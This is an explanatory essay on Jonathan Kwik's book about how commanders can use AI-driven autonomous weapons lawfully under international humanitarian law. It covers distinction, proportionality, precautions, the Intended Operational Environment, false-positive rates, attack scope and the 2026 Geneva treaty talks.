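# Jonathan Kwik's "Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies"

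## The question the book asks and the law it starts from

*Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), by Jonathan Kwik, is a legal monograph on how military commanders can use AI-driven weapons without breaking international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Kwik is a researcher in international law at the T.M.C. Asser Institute in The Hague. He uses the term "autonomous weapon system" (AWS) for any weapon system that relies at least partly on AI models learned from data. Governments agree that anyone who uses an AWS must comply with IHL, but they have left it unclear how a field commander is to do so during an operation. Kwik wrote the book for that commander.

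In *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), a summary written for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, Kwik describes a commander who has an autonomous weapon system and is about to begin an operation. The weapon may have passed an extensive review, or someone may have smuggled it hastily across a border. The commander must decide whether to use it, how to use it, and what information to base those decisions on.

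Kwik's answer is that a commander can often use an AWS lawfully, with procedures that armed forces already have. The main one is the targeting cycle, in which they repeatedly choose targets, assign weapons, attack and assess the result. Kwik describes control over an AWS as starting long before launch, when the commander studies the technology, the surroundings and the enemy. Control matters most when the commander decides whether and how to use the weapon, and it continues after the attack, when the commander assesses the effects and learns from them. Some planned attacks will fail the legal test, and the commander must then not use the AWS. Even when an attack passes, a weapon without AI may do the job with less trouble. The book ends with three flowcharts that condense all this into one procedure. Some arrows in the second flowchart end at the instruction "REJECT USE". Kwik built that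 flowchart around Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the targeting rules he applies.

The book grew out of Kwik's doctoral thesis, *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), which he defended at the University of Amsterdam on 14 February 2024. The university's notice of the defence, also titled *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), lists T.M. van Engers and T.D. Gill as supervisors and H.G. van der Wilt as co-supervisor. Kwik received the doctorate cum laude, according to the Asser Institute's *PhD researcher Jonathan Kwik sparks debate on AI weapons with groundbreaking dissertation* (2024). T.M.C. Asser Press published the 413-page book in August 2024. Kwik, who had trained as a lawyer, told the University of Amsterdam in an interview that lawyers often have a poor understanding of what AI is, so he spent the first year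 of the project studying only the technology and took first-year classes in computer engineering.

### Three principles of targeting

Kwik and Van Engers (2021) noted in *Algorithmic fog of war*, while the thesis was under way, that IHL regulates both what weapons can do and how people use them. The book is about how people use them. In a French review, *Jonathan Kwik, Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies*, Laugrand (2025) places the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack at the centre of the book's legal analysis. These principles apply to every weapon, from a rifle to a cruise missile.

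Distinction means that a commander may direct attacks only at military targets, such as a tank but not a city bus. Kwik told Koene (2024), in *UvA PhD student*, that an autonomous weapon should in principle be able to separate the two, because they differ in shape, weight and heat output. Soldiers and civilians are harder to tell apart. Kwik described a system that recognises soldiers by features such as a rifle and a uniform. It might mistake a civilian wearing a certain combination of headgear and belt for a soldier, and shoot. Wrongly classing a person or object as a target is called a false positive.

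Proportionality applies when a lawful target is close to civilians. A commander may not attack if the expected harm to those civilians, which the law calls incidental harm and soldiers call collateral damage, would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose a single sniper is firing from the roof of an inhabited apartment block. The sniper is a lawful target, but a bomb that would bring down the whole building, with dozens of residents inside, would still be unlawful if it could achieve nothing more than killing the sniper. The commander must weigh the expected harm against the expected advantage at the time of the decision, and so needs some idea beforehand of what the weapon will do.

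The principle of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians, even when an attack would satisfy the other two principles. They have to check the target, choose weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and give warning where circumstances permit. A commander who plans to bomb a bridge might wait until night, when few people cross it. In his conversation with Koene, Kwik gave the example of warning residents so they can leave before a bombing. He added that the rule is open to interpretation because it does not specify how far in advance the warning must come. Much of the book applies this kind of interpretation to weapons that fail in unfamiliar ways.

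### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most definitions of an AWS depend on what the human does. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law, describes weapons that, once activated, "select targets and apply force without human intervention". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses almost the same words.

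Kwik defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS), in a phrase Laugrand quotes from the book, as a "weapon system utilizing (partial) data-driven AI models". "Data-driven" refers to machine learning, in which engineers train a model on many examples and it learns statistical patterns from them. Older programs instead follow rules that people wrote. Kwik considers this difference the dividing line between contemporary AI and older systems with automatic functions.

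The two definitions cover different weapons. The Mitchell Institute (2024), an American air power research centre, cites the radar-guided Phalanx gun, which has defended ships automatically for decades, and the Iron Dome air defence system, which has a completely autonomous defensive mode. A gun that picks out and shoots down incoming missiles by itself meets the common definition, but it falls outside Kwik's if it follows fixed rules and contains no trained model. A drone that finds vehicles with a trained image-recognition model and then waits for a person to approve each shot meets Kwik's definition but not the common one, because a human intervenes every time. If the same drone fires without approval, it is an AWS under both definitions.

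A book about a commander's judgement has good reason to separate weapons that use machine learning from those that don't. In the Lieber Institute summary, Kwik remarks that a reasonably experienced commander can tell without special training when a rocket launcher would put civilians at undue risk, but could not work out from any amount of experience why a reflection from a stained-glass window makes an otherwise reliable AWS malfunction. That difficulty comes with the trained model, and it remains when a person approves each shot based on what the model has detected.

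The definition is less useful for the ethical debate, because Human Rights Watch (2024) objects to "delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", which applies to a machine with hand-written rules as much as to one with a trained model. Kwik has also described autonomous weapons more loosely in public. He told Koene that they leave a crucial part of the decision to AI and that forces were so far using only approximations of them. One example he gave was the Israeli Harpy, a drone-like missile that searches for enemy radar and destroys it.

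### The commander and the State

Kwik names three parties around the weapon. The Deployer is the commander who decides whether and how to use it, the Operator supervises it over a live link and can intervene, and the Providing Entity supplies it. Kwik calls the Deployer the book's "main protagonist". Laugrand explains that this is because commanders are closest to the battlefield, so they are best placed to exercise enough control over an AWS and have a decisive part in whether an attack respects the law. Commanders also choose settings such as how precisely the system must select its targets, so Kwik concludes that they usually remain responsible for the result. He makes exceptions, and told Koene that a racist programmer who made a system target certain ethnic groups would plainly be to blame.

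Kwik calls a commander's agency over an AWS "actually quite limited", because other people have settled most of what matters before the weapon arrives. They have determined how reliable and how understandable it is, and have tested and reviewed it, or failed to. He therefore divides the legal duties between the State and the commander. The State must test the weapon, review its legality, supply figures for its accuracy and train the people who will use it. It must also state the weapon's Intended Operational Environment (IOE), the conditions for which its makers designed, tested and validated it. The commander must apply this information to one attack at a particular place and time. Throughout the book, Kwik says which of the two is responsible for each legal test, so that commanders do not spend scarce time on questions they cannot answer.

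Kwik does not expect commanders to become engineers. He told the University of Amsterdam that they already have legal and policy advisers, and he foresees a technical adviser who would explain a system's risks in given circumstances and the settings the commander can change. He thinks military organisations should at least guarantee access to such knowledge, but concedes that the law of war does not explicitly require this.

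The concession matters because the division of labour depends on commanders getting information from the State. The commander's task is manageable with accurate test results and a clear IOE. But a commander with the smuggled weapon in Kwik's example may have neither, and would then have to judge the weapon without the help the scheme relies on.

### Existing law or new rules

In an interview that the Asser Institute (2024) published on the day he defended his thesis, Kwik proposed to reinterpret existing IHL in light of AI's particular characteristics "instead of advocating for entirely new laws". One reason he gives is that the treaties are abstract enough to cover technology their drafters never saw, and that the same rules already apply to guns, bombs, missiles and cyberattacks. His model is the Tallinn Manual, in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies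 to cyber operations. He offered the thesis as groundwork for a similar manual on AI, and according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*, he is now on the team drafting one.

His other reason is that he does not believe a ban would work. Armed forces already use AI for targeting, and he told the Asser Institute that it is "almost impossible to prohibit the military use of AI" because it has so many advantages. He also told Koene that a force without AI would be at a strategic disadvantage against opponents that have it. He thinks it is more productive to study the weapons and improve the procedures for their use.

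This argument is about military AI in general, which includes analyzing intelligence and searching for supply routes. Campaigners for a treaty want something narrower. Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that most of them call for prohibitions on systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. "Meaningful human control" is a widely used but disputed phrase for the demand that people keep real control over weapons that act on their own. Kwik's doubts about a general ban do not apply to a treaty of that kind, and he seems to accept this. In the same conversation with Koene, he noted that treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons and said he would not rule out international agreements on the use of certain autonomous weapons.

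Advocates of new rules start from a change in the weapons. Human Rights Watch observed that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but within limits on the types of target, the length of the operation, the area and the environment. Advances in AI are producing systems in which the machine would determine where, when and against what to use force. Kwik wants similar limits on their use, which he calls context controls. According to Laugrand, he regards them as obligations that commanders already have under the principle of precautions. He and the advocates of new rules therefore disagree less about what a commander should do than about whether existing law clearly requires it. Kwik's interpretation may be right, but it does not bind governments, and a State can adopt a looser reading of "feasible". A treaty would settle the point for the States that joined it.

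Human Rights Watch mentions other reasons for a treaty that lie outside IHL: ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons, the danger of an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war. A commander who followed Kwik's flowcharts perfectly would not address any of these concerns.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war and has Kwik as an academic partner, also wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the ICRC's warning that "unconstrained development and use" of these weapons raises serious legal, ethical and humanitarian problems. In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called for a binding agreement on their manufacture and deployment. According to JURIST's *Autonomous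 weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they noted that even arms manufacturers had asked for more clarity about the law.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have pursued the question mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 States Parties. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which works by consensus. Critics blame this method for the group's slow pace. Kwik has twice lectured to diplomats in Geneva on the technology at the invitation of the UN's disarmament office.

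On 5 September 2026 the experts ended three years of work by agreeing on a text. Human Rights Watch welcomed its characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, its statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It also listed what was cut from the final version after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The text no longer referred to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it covered only IHL, where earlier wording had covered all international law. Several of these cuts bear directly on Kwik's scheme, because a commander cannot fix matters such as reliability and explainability at the front and has to leave them to the State.

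Support for a treaty was nevertheless growing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that favoured negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed in late October that states negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and produce a draft protocol by 2028.

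The parties met in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026 to decide on the next mandate, but reached only a minimal consensus. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

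## Judging the weapon and the place before an attack

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed meaningful human control for more than a decade without agreeing on what it consists of. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 and left its content open to give governments room to negotiate. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), published before the thesis, Kwik tried to turn the phrase into a series of steps for a commander. Laugrand calls the resulting framework central to the book because Kwik refers to it throughout.

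### How Kwik built the framework

Kwik thought the debate had stalled because every organisation published its own list of requirements. The lists from Article 36 and the ICRC, for example, overlap on several points, but only Article 36 asks for transparent technology. Because there were dozens of lists, he gave up on reconciling them item by item and looked for what they had in common.

Kwik collected statements that States, international organisations, NGOs and scholars published between 2013 and 2021, and kept those that named something as necessary or helpful for human control. He sorted them into six categories from a 2020 study by Amanda Eklund, then merged and split these into five: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. "Weaponeering" is the military term for choosing the means to produce a desired effect on a target, and Kwik calls it "weapon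 selection" in the book. He used phrases such as "is a function of" and "would require", which show that one element depends on another, to put the elements in order.

Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whether it came from a government or a single academic. The framework therefore lists what people have asked for when they call for control, which may be more or less than the law requires. Kwik acknowledged this and said the next step was to test each element against IHL. A peer reviewer, whose report the journal published with the article, complained that the draft merely summarised other people's proposals and that only the synthesis was new. That is largely true, but the synthesis puts the proposals in an order that a commander can follow.

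The order of the steps comes from military practice. In the Lieber Institute summary, Kwik compares his method to Phases 3 to 6 of NATO's targeting cycle. In those phases, staff analyse which weapons could do the job, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. Awareness fits roughly into Phase 3 and weapon selection into Phase 4. Commanders set most context controls while deciding and planning.

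### From awareness to assessment

The commander starts by learning about the weapon, including its sensors and munitions, the tasks its software performs, and how often it makes mistakes. The commander must also know the place, which armed forces already study through intelligence and reconnaissance, and keep that knowledge up to date. Finally, the commander must understand how the weapon will react to the place. Kwik remarks that an artillery officer who cannot allow for the wind is a bad commander. He also includes the enemy's likely countermeasures in what the commander must understand about how the weapon will react.

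Once informed, the commander decides whether to use the AWS. Kwik regards this decision as the strongest form of control over any weapon, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can still refuse to use it.

A commander who goes ahead can add three kinds of what Kwik calls context controls. One kind, system controls, consists of settings on the weapon. The commander can restrict its tasks, targets or munitions, or set it to hold fire until someone fires at it. Some systems can keep learning during a mission, which helps them adapt but makes them harder to predict, so the commander may switch this off. If the designers did not provide a setting that lawful use would require, the commander has to choose another weapon.

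Operational controls limit the area, the time or the surroundings in which a weapon operates. A commander can confine a drone to a set of coordinates, or close a road so that civilian cars stay out of the area. Time limits matter because the chance of a failure grows the longer a weapon is active. In the Asser Institute's *I am bridging the gap between the technical and the legal domains* (2024), the interview from the day of his thesis defence, Kwik imagined a drone left on for half an hour that works well for twenty-five minutes but might then attack a hospital.

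The third kind, linked control, is live supervision by the Operator. This was the only element on which Kwik could not find common ground among his sources. Some insisted that a human must take part in real time, while others denied that the law requires it. He kept linked control in the framework and left the dispute open.

Live supervision also raises practical doubts. Kwik and Van Engers note that armed forces want autonomy partly because links fail underwater, underground and wherever the enemy jams them. Even with a working link, the Operator may have little real control. Kwik gathered three explanations from the literature: the Operator does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or knows too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, goes further and argues that under realistic conditions supervision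 becomes rubber-stamping, because decisions come too fast for people. If that is right, live supervision cannot make up for a commander's choice of the wrong weapon for the place.

Kwik treats predictability and accountability as results of the earlier steps. Someone who understands the weapon and the place, and has limited what the weapon may do, can foresee the likely outcome and therefore answer for the decision. However, a commander's ignorance of a risk is still a problem in criminal law.

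The cycle ends with assessment, a step that few of Kwik's sources mentioned. He added it because every sound decision process, including military targeting, includes assessment.

### When nobody can see inside the weapon

Awareness requires that somebody can find out how the weapon makes its decisions, and with a trained model people often can't. Kwik and Van Engers call a system opaque, or a "black box", when outsiders can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. One cause is the number of variables, since nobody can picture a function of seventeen of them. Another is the structure of deep neural networks, where thousands of simple units each contribute a little and no single unit determines the result. Opacity comes in degrees, and a weapon that combines several models can be opaque as a whole even if engineers understand each model separately.

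Armed forces tolerate opacity because opaque models often perform better. For a task such as recognising vehicles in a crowded street, programmers may be unable to write adequate rules by hand.

Kwik and Van Engers concluded that using fully opaque AI could violate IHL, although they found no rule that expressly prohibits opaque AI. They argued that many existing rules rely on foresight. If nobody can foresee how a weapon will react, the State cannot properly review it and the commander cannot judge proportionality.

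This does not rule out partly opaque systems. Drawing on earlier work, Kwik and Van Engers suggest that a commander probably only needs to understand how changes in the surroundings, and in the commander's own instructions, alter what the weapon does. Designers have to make that possible during development and pass on the weaknesses they find. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that the developers had put too little emphasis on finding the system's weaknesses, so the crews did not know about them.

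Kwik repeated the main point in the 2022 article, writing that a commander who lacks technical awareness because the system is not transparent cannot use it lawfully. He added that techniques for explaining a model's decisions exist, but that the black box problem remains difficult to overcome. Another of the article's peer reviewers called the draft excellent and had only one criticism, that Kwik "possibly underestimates" the black box character of AI in his discussion of awareness.

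The criticism has some force even against the published version, in which Kwik argues that a commander can make up for poor awareness with much stricter context controls. But to choose the right restriction, the commander needs some idea of what makes the weapon fail. A shorter mission in a smaller area reduces the opportunities for any failure, but it does not protect people on a street that contains whatever triggers the failure.

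Kwik has since emphasised the problem more. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), he observes that the tools that explain a model's decisions can themselves be wrong or misleading, and that nobody can predict how a trained model will behave on every possible input. He and Van Engers also wrote a later article on balancing explainability against performance. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* summarises the dilemma: a weapon that performs worse makes more errors, but a less explainable one makes it harder to hold its users legally accountable.

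### Why experience is a poor guide

Experience helps a commander little because a trained model may work consistently for a long time and then fail abruptly on something a person would hardly notice, as in Kwik's case of the stained-glass window. Laugrand lists the causes of failure that Kwik examines: problems with the training data, human error, faults in a component or the whole system, and use outside the intended conditions.

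If the training examples are few, biased or unlike the battlefield, the model will make mistakes there, and good military data are hard to collect. The model may also learn to rely on an irrelevant feature of its examples. Kwik retells a famous story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly from enemy tanks accurately. It had learned to tell overcast skies from sunny ones, because the weather differed between the two sets of pictures. Tests that used similar pictures would not have revealed the error, and the network would have failed in different weather.

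Models can fail because of things that no officer would list as a hazard when planning an attack. Experiments have confirmed that models can rely on cues that people ignore. In one that Kwik cites, researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat, and image classifiers mistook it for an elephant, while people still recognised the cat by its outline. He also mentions a Tesla whose driving system failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. His examples in the Lieber Institute summary are snow and harmless-looking turtles.

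Unfamiliar conditions make such failures more likely. ARI warns that a targeting algorithm trained for one environment will produce confident but wrong results in another, and that operators cannot be counted on to notice in time. An enemy can also cause failures by manipulating the weapon's sensor input or corrupting its training data.

More testing reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it, because no one can list every situation a weapon might encounter. The law does not require the problem to be eliminated. Kwik and Van Engers note that no weapon has ever been accurate every time and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But the commander does need a way to know where failures are rare enough.

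### The Intended Operational Environment

Kwik uses the Intended Operational Environment (IOE) to describe the conditions a weapon is meant for. His example is a weapon for use against regular forces in "medium-to-low-density towns and suburbs", in daytime and without extreme weather. Programmers choose training data to fit this description, legal reviewers test the weapon and judge its legality under the same conditions, and the commander compares the description with the place and time of the planned attack.

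If the two match, the commander can rely on the reviewers' legal assessment without repeating it. If they differ, for example because the attack is at night or the enemy are irregular fighters in civilian clothes, the commander can no longer rely on that assessment. According to Kwik, using a weapon outside its IOE also has legal consequences.

The idea has precedents. Kwik and Van Engers had already noted that a State can approve a weapon on condition that its forces use it only in certain circumstances. They mention the Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle that operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, a well-mapped and fairly unchanging area. Kwik also cites a 2023 US Department of Defense directive that requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved autonomous weapon if changes, such as those to its intended operational environments, take it substantially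 outside what the earlier review covered.

An IOE is useful because it is short enough to check under pressure. But it is written in human terms, and a model may be sensitive to things that nobody thought to include. A quiet suburb in good daylight fits Kwik's example perfectly, and it may still have a church with a stained-glass window. Staying within the IOE makes surprises less likely but cannot exclude them. A commander also has to judge whether heavy rain is "extreme" and when daytime ends.

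### What the performance figures mean

Even inside the IOE, the commander has to know how well the weapon performs. According to Laugrand, Kwik examines four measures. Accuracy, in its simplest form, is the share of classifications that the system gets right. Robustness is how well it keeps working when its inputs vary or someone interferes with them. Understandability is how well people can understand why it acts as it does. Kwik and Van Engers had defined the fourth, reliability, in engineering terms as the probability that a system performs satisfactorily for a given period "under specified operating conditions". A reliability figure without those conditions is therefore incomplete, which is another reason for stating an IOE.

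With older weapons, accuracy mostly meant how close a shot landed to the point of aim. Kwik and Van Engers cite the M-87 Orkan rocket, which the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. An autonomous weapon may hit what it aims at and still kill the wrong people because it misidentified them. The commander therefore needs to know how many of the targets the weapon reports are false positives.

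A single percentage does not answer that question. Consider an invented example, which does not come from Kwik. A classifier recognises 99% of tanks as tanks, and correctly rejects 99% of all other vehicles. It scans an area with 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles, and then a second area with 10 tanks and only 90 other vehicles. On average, the results are:

| | 990 other vehicles | 90 other vehicles |
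|---|---|---|
| Tanks it detects | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Other vehicles it takes for tanks | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of detections that are wrong | 50% | about 8% |

The classifier is 99% accurate in both areas, but half the "tanks" it reports in the first are civilian vehicles, because that area has so many civilian vehicles that 1% of them is as many as nearly all of its tanks. In general, the share of detections that are wrong is *fN* / (*hT* + *fN*), where *T* is the number of targets, *N* is the number of other objects, *h* is the share of targets the system detects, and *f* is the share of other objects it wrongly detects. The manufacturer can measure *h* and *f*, but the commander has to estimate *T* and *N* from intelligence about the place.

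The calculation also assumes that the classifier's error rate is the same everywhere, when it actually depends on what the other vehicles are. According to Laugrand, Kwik stresses that a system's ability to recognise targets varies with the moment and the surroundings, and gives the example of a weapon that cannot tell a tram from a tank. Suppose that one in every hundred non-targets in its tests was a tram, and that it mistook every tram for a tank but produced no other false positives. Its makers could truthfully report that it rejects 99% of non-targets. Yet it would fire at every tram on a tram line, while producing no false positives in open country, where there are no trams.

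Kwik's remedy is a context control, in which the commander confines the weapon to an area without trams. The weapon still recognises trams poorly, but this no longer matters. The example illustrates well how the parts of the framework fit together, since the commander has to combine knowledge that the weapon misidentifies trams with knowledge of where the tram lines are. It is also an unusually easy case, because trams run on fixed rails that appear on maps.

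Kwik's 2025 paper describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a drone model has passed extensive tests that included the clothing people usually wear in the region. During a month of operations, the drones kill several civilians because a traditional pattern, seen from one particular angle, makes the software misclassify the wearer. Nobody could have known this beforehand, so no commander could have limited the drones' use to avoid it. Several platoons have similar incidents, and each commander may think their own was a freak accident.

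Kwik argues that if the platoons had shared their reports, they would probably have noticed that the victims were local civilians and could have stopped or restricted the drones before the month was over, even without knowing the technical cause. Reviewers could then have barred the drones from regions where people wear such patterns. NATO doctrine already provides for this learning in its final phase, but Kwik concedes that armed forces often neglect it. He cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that the United States devotes too few resources to collecting data after its attacks. Most assessments cover whether the attack achieved its military aim and whether the target needs another strike, but they rarely count the civilians harmed.

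## Deciding whether the attack is lawful and the weapon worth using

The targeting rules in Additional Protocol I apply to each "attack", so a commander needs to know where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, but it does not limit how long or how large an attack can be. The lack of a limit rarely matters with a rifle, because a person decides on every shot. But a commander who activates an AWS once may cause a dozen shots over several hours, at targets kilometres apart.

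### Counting the attacks

Kwik uses "attack scope" to mean how many of a weapon's engagements count as one attack. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), his paper for the International Conference on Cyber Conflict, proposes a way to determine it. The paper argues that vagueness about the scope has held back the debate, because the scope affects whether autonomous weapons can be lawful at all. The commander must make a legal judgement before each attack, so counting every shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while counting each activation as one would let a single judgement cover a great deal of autonomous activity.

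Kwik distinguishes four levels at which to define an attack. At the narrowest level, "shot", each shot is an attack. At the "single" level, an attack consists of all shots at the same target, and at the "group" level, it is a burst of shots at a small group of targets. At the "signature" level, it consists of all shots at targets that share a characteristic, such as being enemy tanks.

In a summary of the paper, the Asser Institute (2024) gives the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon system at noon against a tank platoon. The weapon fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander sends the same system against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, counting targets gives eight, and counting activations gives two, while Kwik's method gives five.

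He groups engagements into one attack if they are close together in time and space, and how close they must be depends on the context. The institute does not explain how he counts five attacks. Most likely, the platoon's tanks were close enough together for the noon engagement to count as one attack, while the tanks on the city's routes were far enough apart to count as four. Similarly, Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol prohibits bombardments that treat several clearly separated military objectives in a town as a single objective.

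Whether an attack is proportionate can depend on how many attacks the strikes count as. Suppose that three of the tanks in the city are on empty roads and the fourth is beside a busy clinic, where the commander expects ten civilians to die. If this is one attack, the commander weighs ten deaths against the destruction of four tanks. If it is four attacks, the commander must weigh all ten deaths against the destruction of the fourth tank alone, and may have to leave it. Some governments, including the United Kingdom's, declared when they ratified the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole". On that reading, a commander doesn't have to justify each bomb in a raid separately, but someone still has to decide what counts as the whole attack.

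The number of attacks also determines how often the commander has to verify the targets. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. If the afternoon's launch contains four attacks, this duty arises four times.

It is less clear whether a commander can complete the check before launch. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reads the ICRC as suggesting that the commander must, and argues that this is impossible when the weapon chooses its own targets within a category. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. A commander who sends a weapon to look for tanks cannot identify the particular tank until the weapon has found it.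 The proportionality test presupposes a military target, so a commander who has not finished verifying the target cannot finish weighing the harm either.

Any method of grouping engagements, including Kwik's, faces this difficulty. If soldiers are already watching the platoon when the commander launches the weapon, they have identified the tanks and little is left for the machine to decide. If the weapon is searching for tanks nobody has seen, the commander can verify only the type of target and the search area, regardless of how many attacks the lawyers count.

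### Indiscriminate attacks

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks not directed at a specific military objective. It also prohibits the use of weapons that cannot be directed at one, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) treats the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature as a separate prohibition. With older weapons, the difference between an indiscriminate attack and an indiscriminate weapon is clear. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a crowd attacks indiscriminately, but the rifle is not an indiscriminate weapon because it can be aimed.

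The difference is harder to see with an AWS because its ability to identify a target depends on where it is used, as with the weapon that mistakes trams for tanks.

Critics often argue that AWS violate the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people and objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that these critics misunderstand the principle, define AWS too broadly and ignore how armed forces develop and use them. Current practice partly supports this reply. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes forces using AWS against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. But it warns that forces are loosening the limits on where and against what they use them. An argument based on how carefully armed forces use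 AWS today will not apply to a weapon that searches a town for fighters.

Under Kwik's solution, a commander can rely on the reviewers' finding that the weapon is discriminate when using it within its Intended Operational Environment (IOE). The book's published table of contents refers to a presumption that the weapon is indiscriminate outside the IOE. Laugrand reports a stricter position, that using an AWS outside the scenarios its makers designed it for should in itself violate the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

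The difference matters to a commander who has good evidence about the new conditions. Suppose the IOE covers only daytime, but the State has since found in tests that the weapon's infrared camera works equally well at night. The commander could use these results to rebut a presumption. If leaving the IOE is a violation in itself, the results don't help the commander until someone changes the IOE.

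A presumption fits the treaty better. Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct the weapon at a military objective or if the weapon can't be directed at one. Using the weapon outside the IOE is strong evidence of both failures but doesn't prove either. The stricter rule would be easier to apply under pressure, but it would make an attack unlawful because of what a document omits, even if the weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians perfectly.

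According to Laugrand, Kwik also holds that using an AWS without a human operator validating the targets beforehand should count as a violation. If this means that a person must approve each target, it would prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, and it would settle the dispute over live supervision that Kwik left open in 2022. The condition fits the rest of his framework more easily if it means that a person must approve the types of target before launch.

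### Proportionality when the weapon may err

The proportionality test requires staff to foresee an attack's effects, which is harder with an AWS. For a missile aimed at a known building, they can estimate how many people are inside and how far the blast will reach. If an AWS is searching a district, they may not know which street it will fire on, so they have to consider everyone it might endanger.

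A civilian whom the weapon mistakes for a soldier is hard to account for in this calculation, because that civilian is the target, not someone near it. If a commander left such errors out, a weapon with many false positives could appear proportionate. The duty to verify targets and the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks would then have to prevent its use, but neither sets a maximum error rate.

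Kwik wrote in 2025 that the law lets commanders act without certainty if their decisions are reasonable, but that they still need a minimum of knowledge and must reduce their uncertainty where feasible. He quoted the scholar Pablo Kalmanovitz, who thinks the practical question is what someone has done to determine and limit the risks. By that standard, a commander who asked for the weapon's error rates and compared the test conditions with the battlefield is in a much better position than one who did neither, even if both weapons then make the same mistake.

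Laugrand notes that Kwik also discusses when the commander must make the calculation. The scope of an attack matters here because an estimate for one attack does not automatically cover the next. A commander who launches at dawn may correctly expect no civilians in a market square, but that estimate no longer holds once the stalls open.

### Precautions and what is feasible

Even if the expected harm is proportionate, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires the commander to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. With a bomb, this might mean using a smaller warhead or attacking at a different time. An AWS offers more choices, and the University of Amsterdam's abstract of the book mentions extra precautions "unique to AWS technology".

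Laugrand attributes to Kwik the view that all the context controls are obligations. This would not require a new rule, because Article 57 already requires the commander to use any feasible setting that would reduce the danger to civilians.

Much then depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. A later treaty on incendiary weapons describes feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", considering all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Under that definition, a commander has little excuse for omitting a precaution that takes almost no effort. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon mistakes trams for tanks, and can exclude the tram line from its search area in a minute, has no good reason not to do so.

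A commander may have military reasons to leave out other controls. Closing a road takes troops who may be needed elsewhere, a smaller search area may let the enemy escape, and a live link may reveal where the Operator is. The treaty does not specify how much danger to soldiers or to the mission the commander must accept to spare civilians, so two conscientious commanders could reach different answers. Kwik's interpretation requires the commander to have a reason for leaving out a control, but it does not determine which reasons are good enough.

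Feasibility also depends on what the commander knows. Commanders cannot be expected to keep the weapon away from the trams if nobody has told them about the trams. The duty to add controls is therefore weakest where the State has tested the weapon least, unless the commander treats the missing information as a reason to reject it.

In 2025 Kwik was more cautious about how far the duty extends after an attack. He recommended that forces keep reviewing their AI systems in light of failures, but called this a "framework" rather than a norm because existing law might not require it, particularly on a restrictive reading. He suggested that on a more permissive reading it would fit the duty in Article 57(1) to take constant care to spare civilians. His caution matters because forces often discover which safeguards they need only after a weapon has failed, and existing law may require commanders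 to use known safeguards without clearly requiring anyone to look for new ones.

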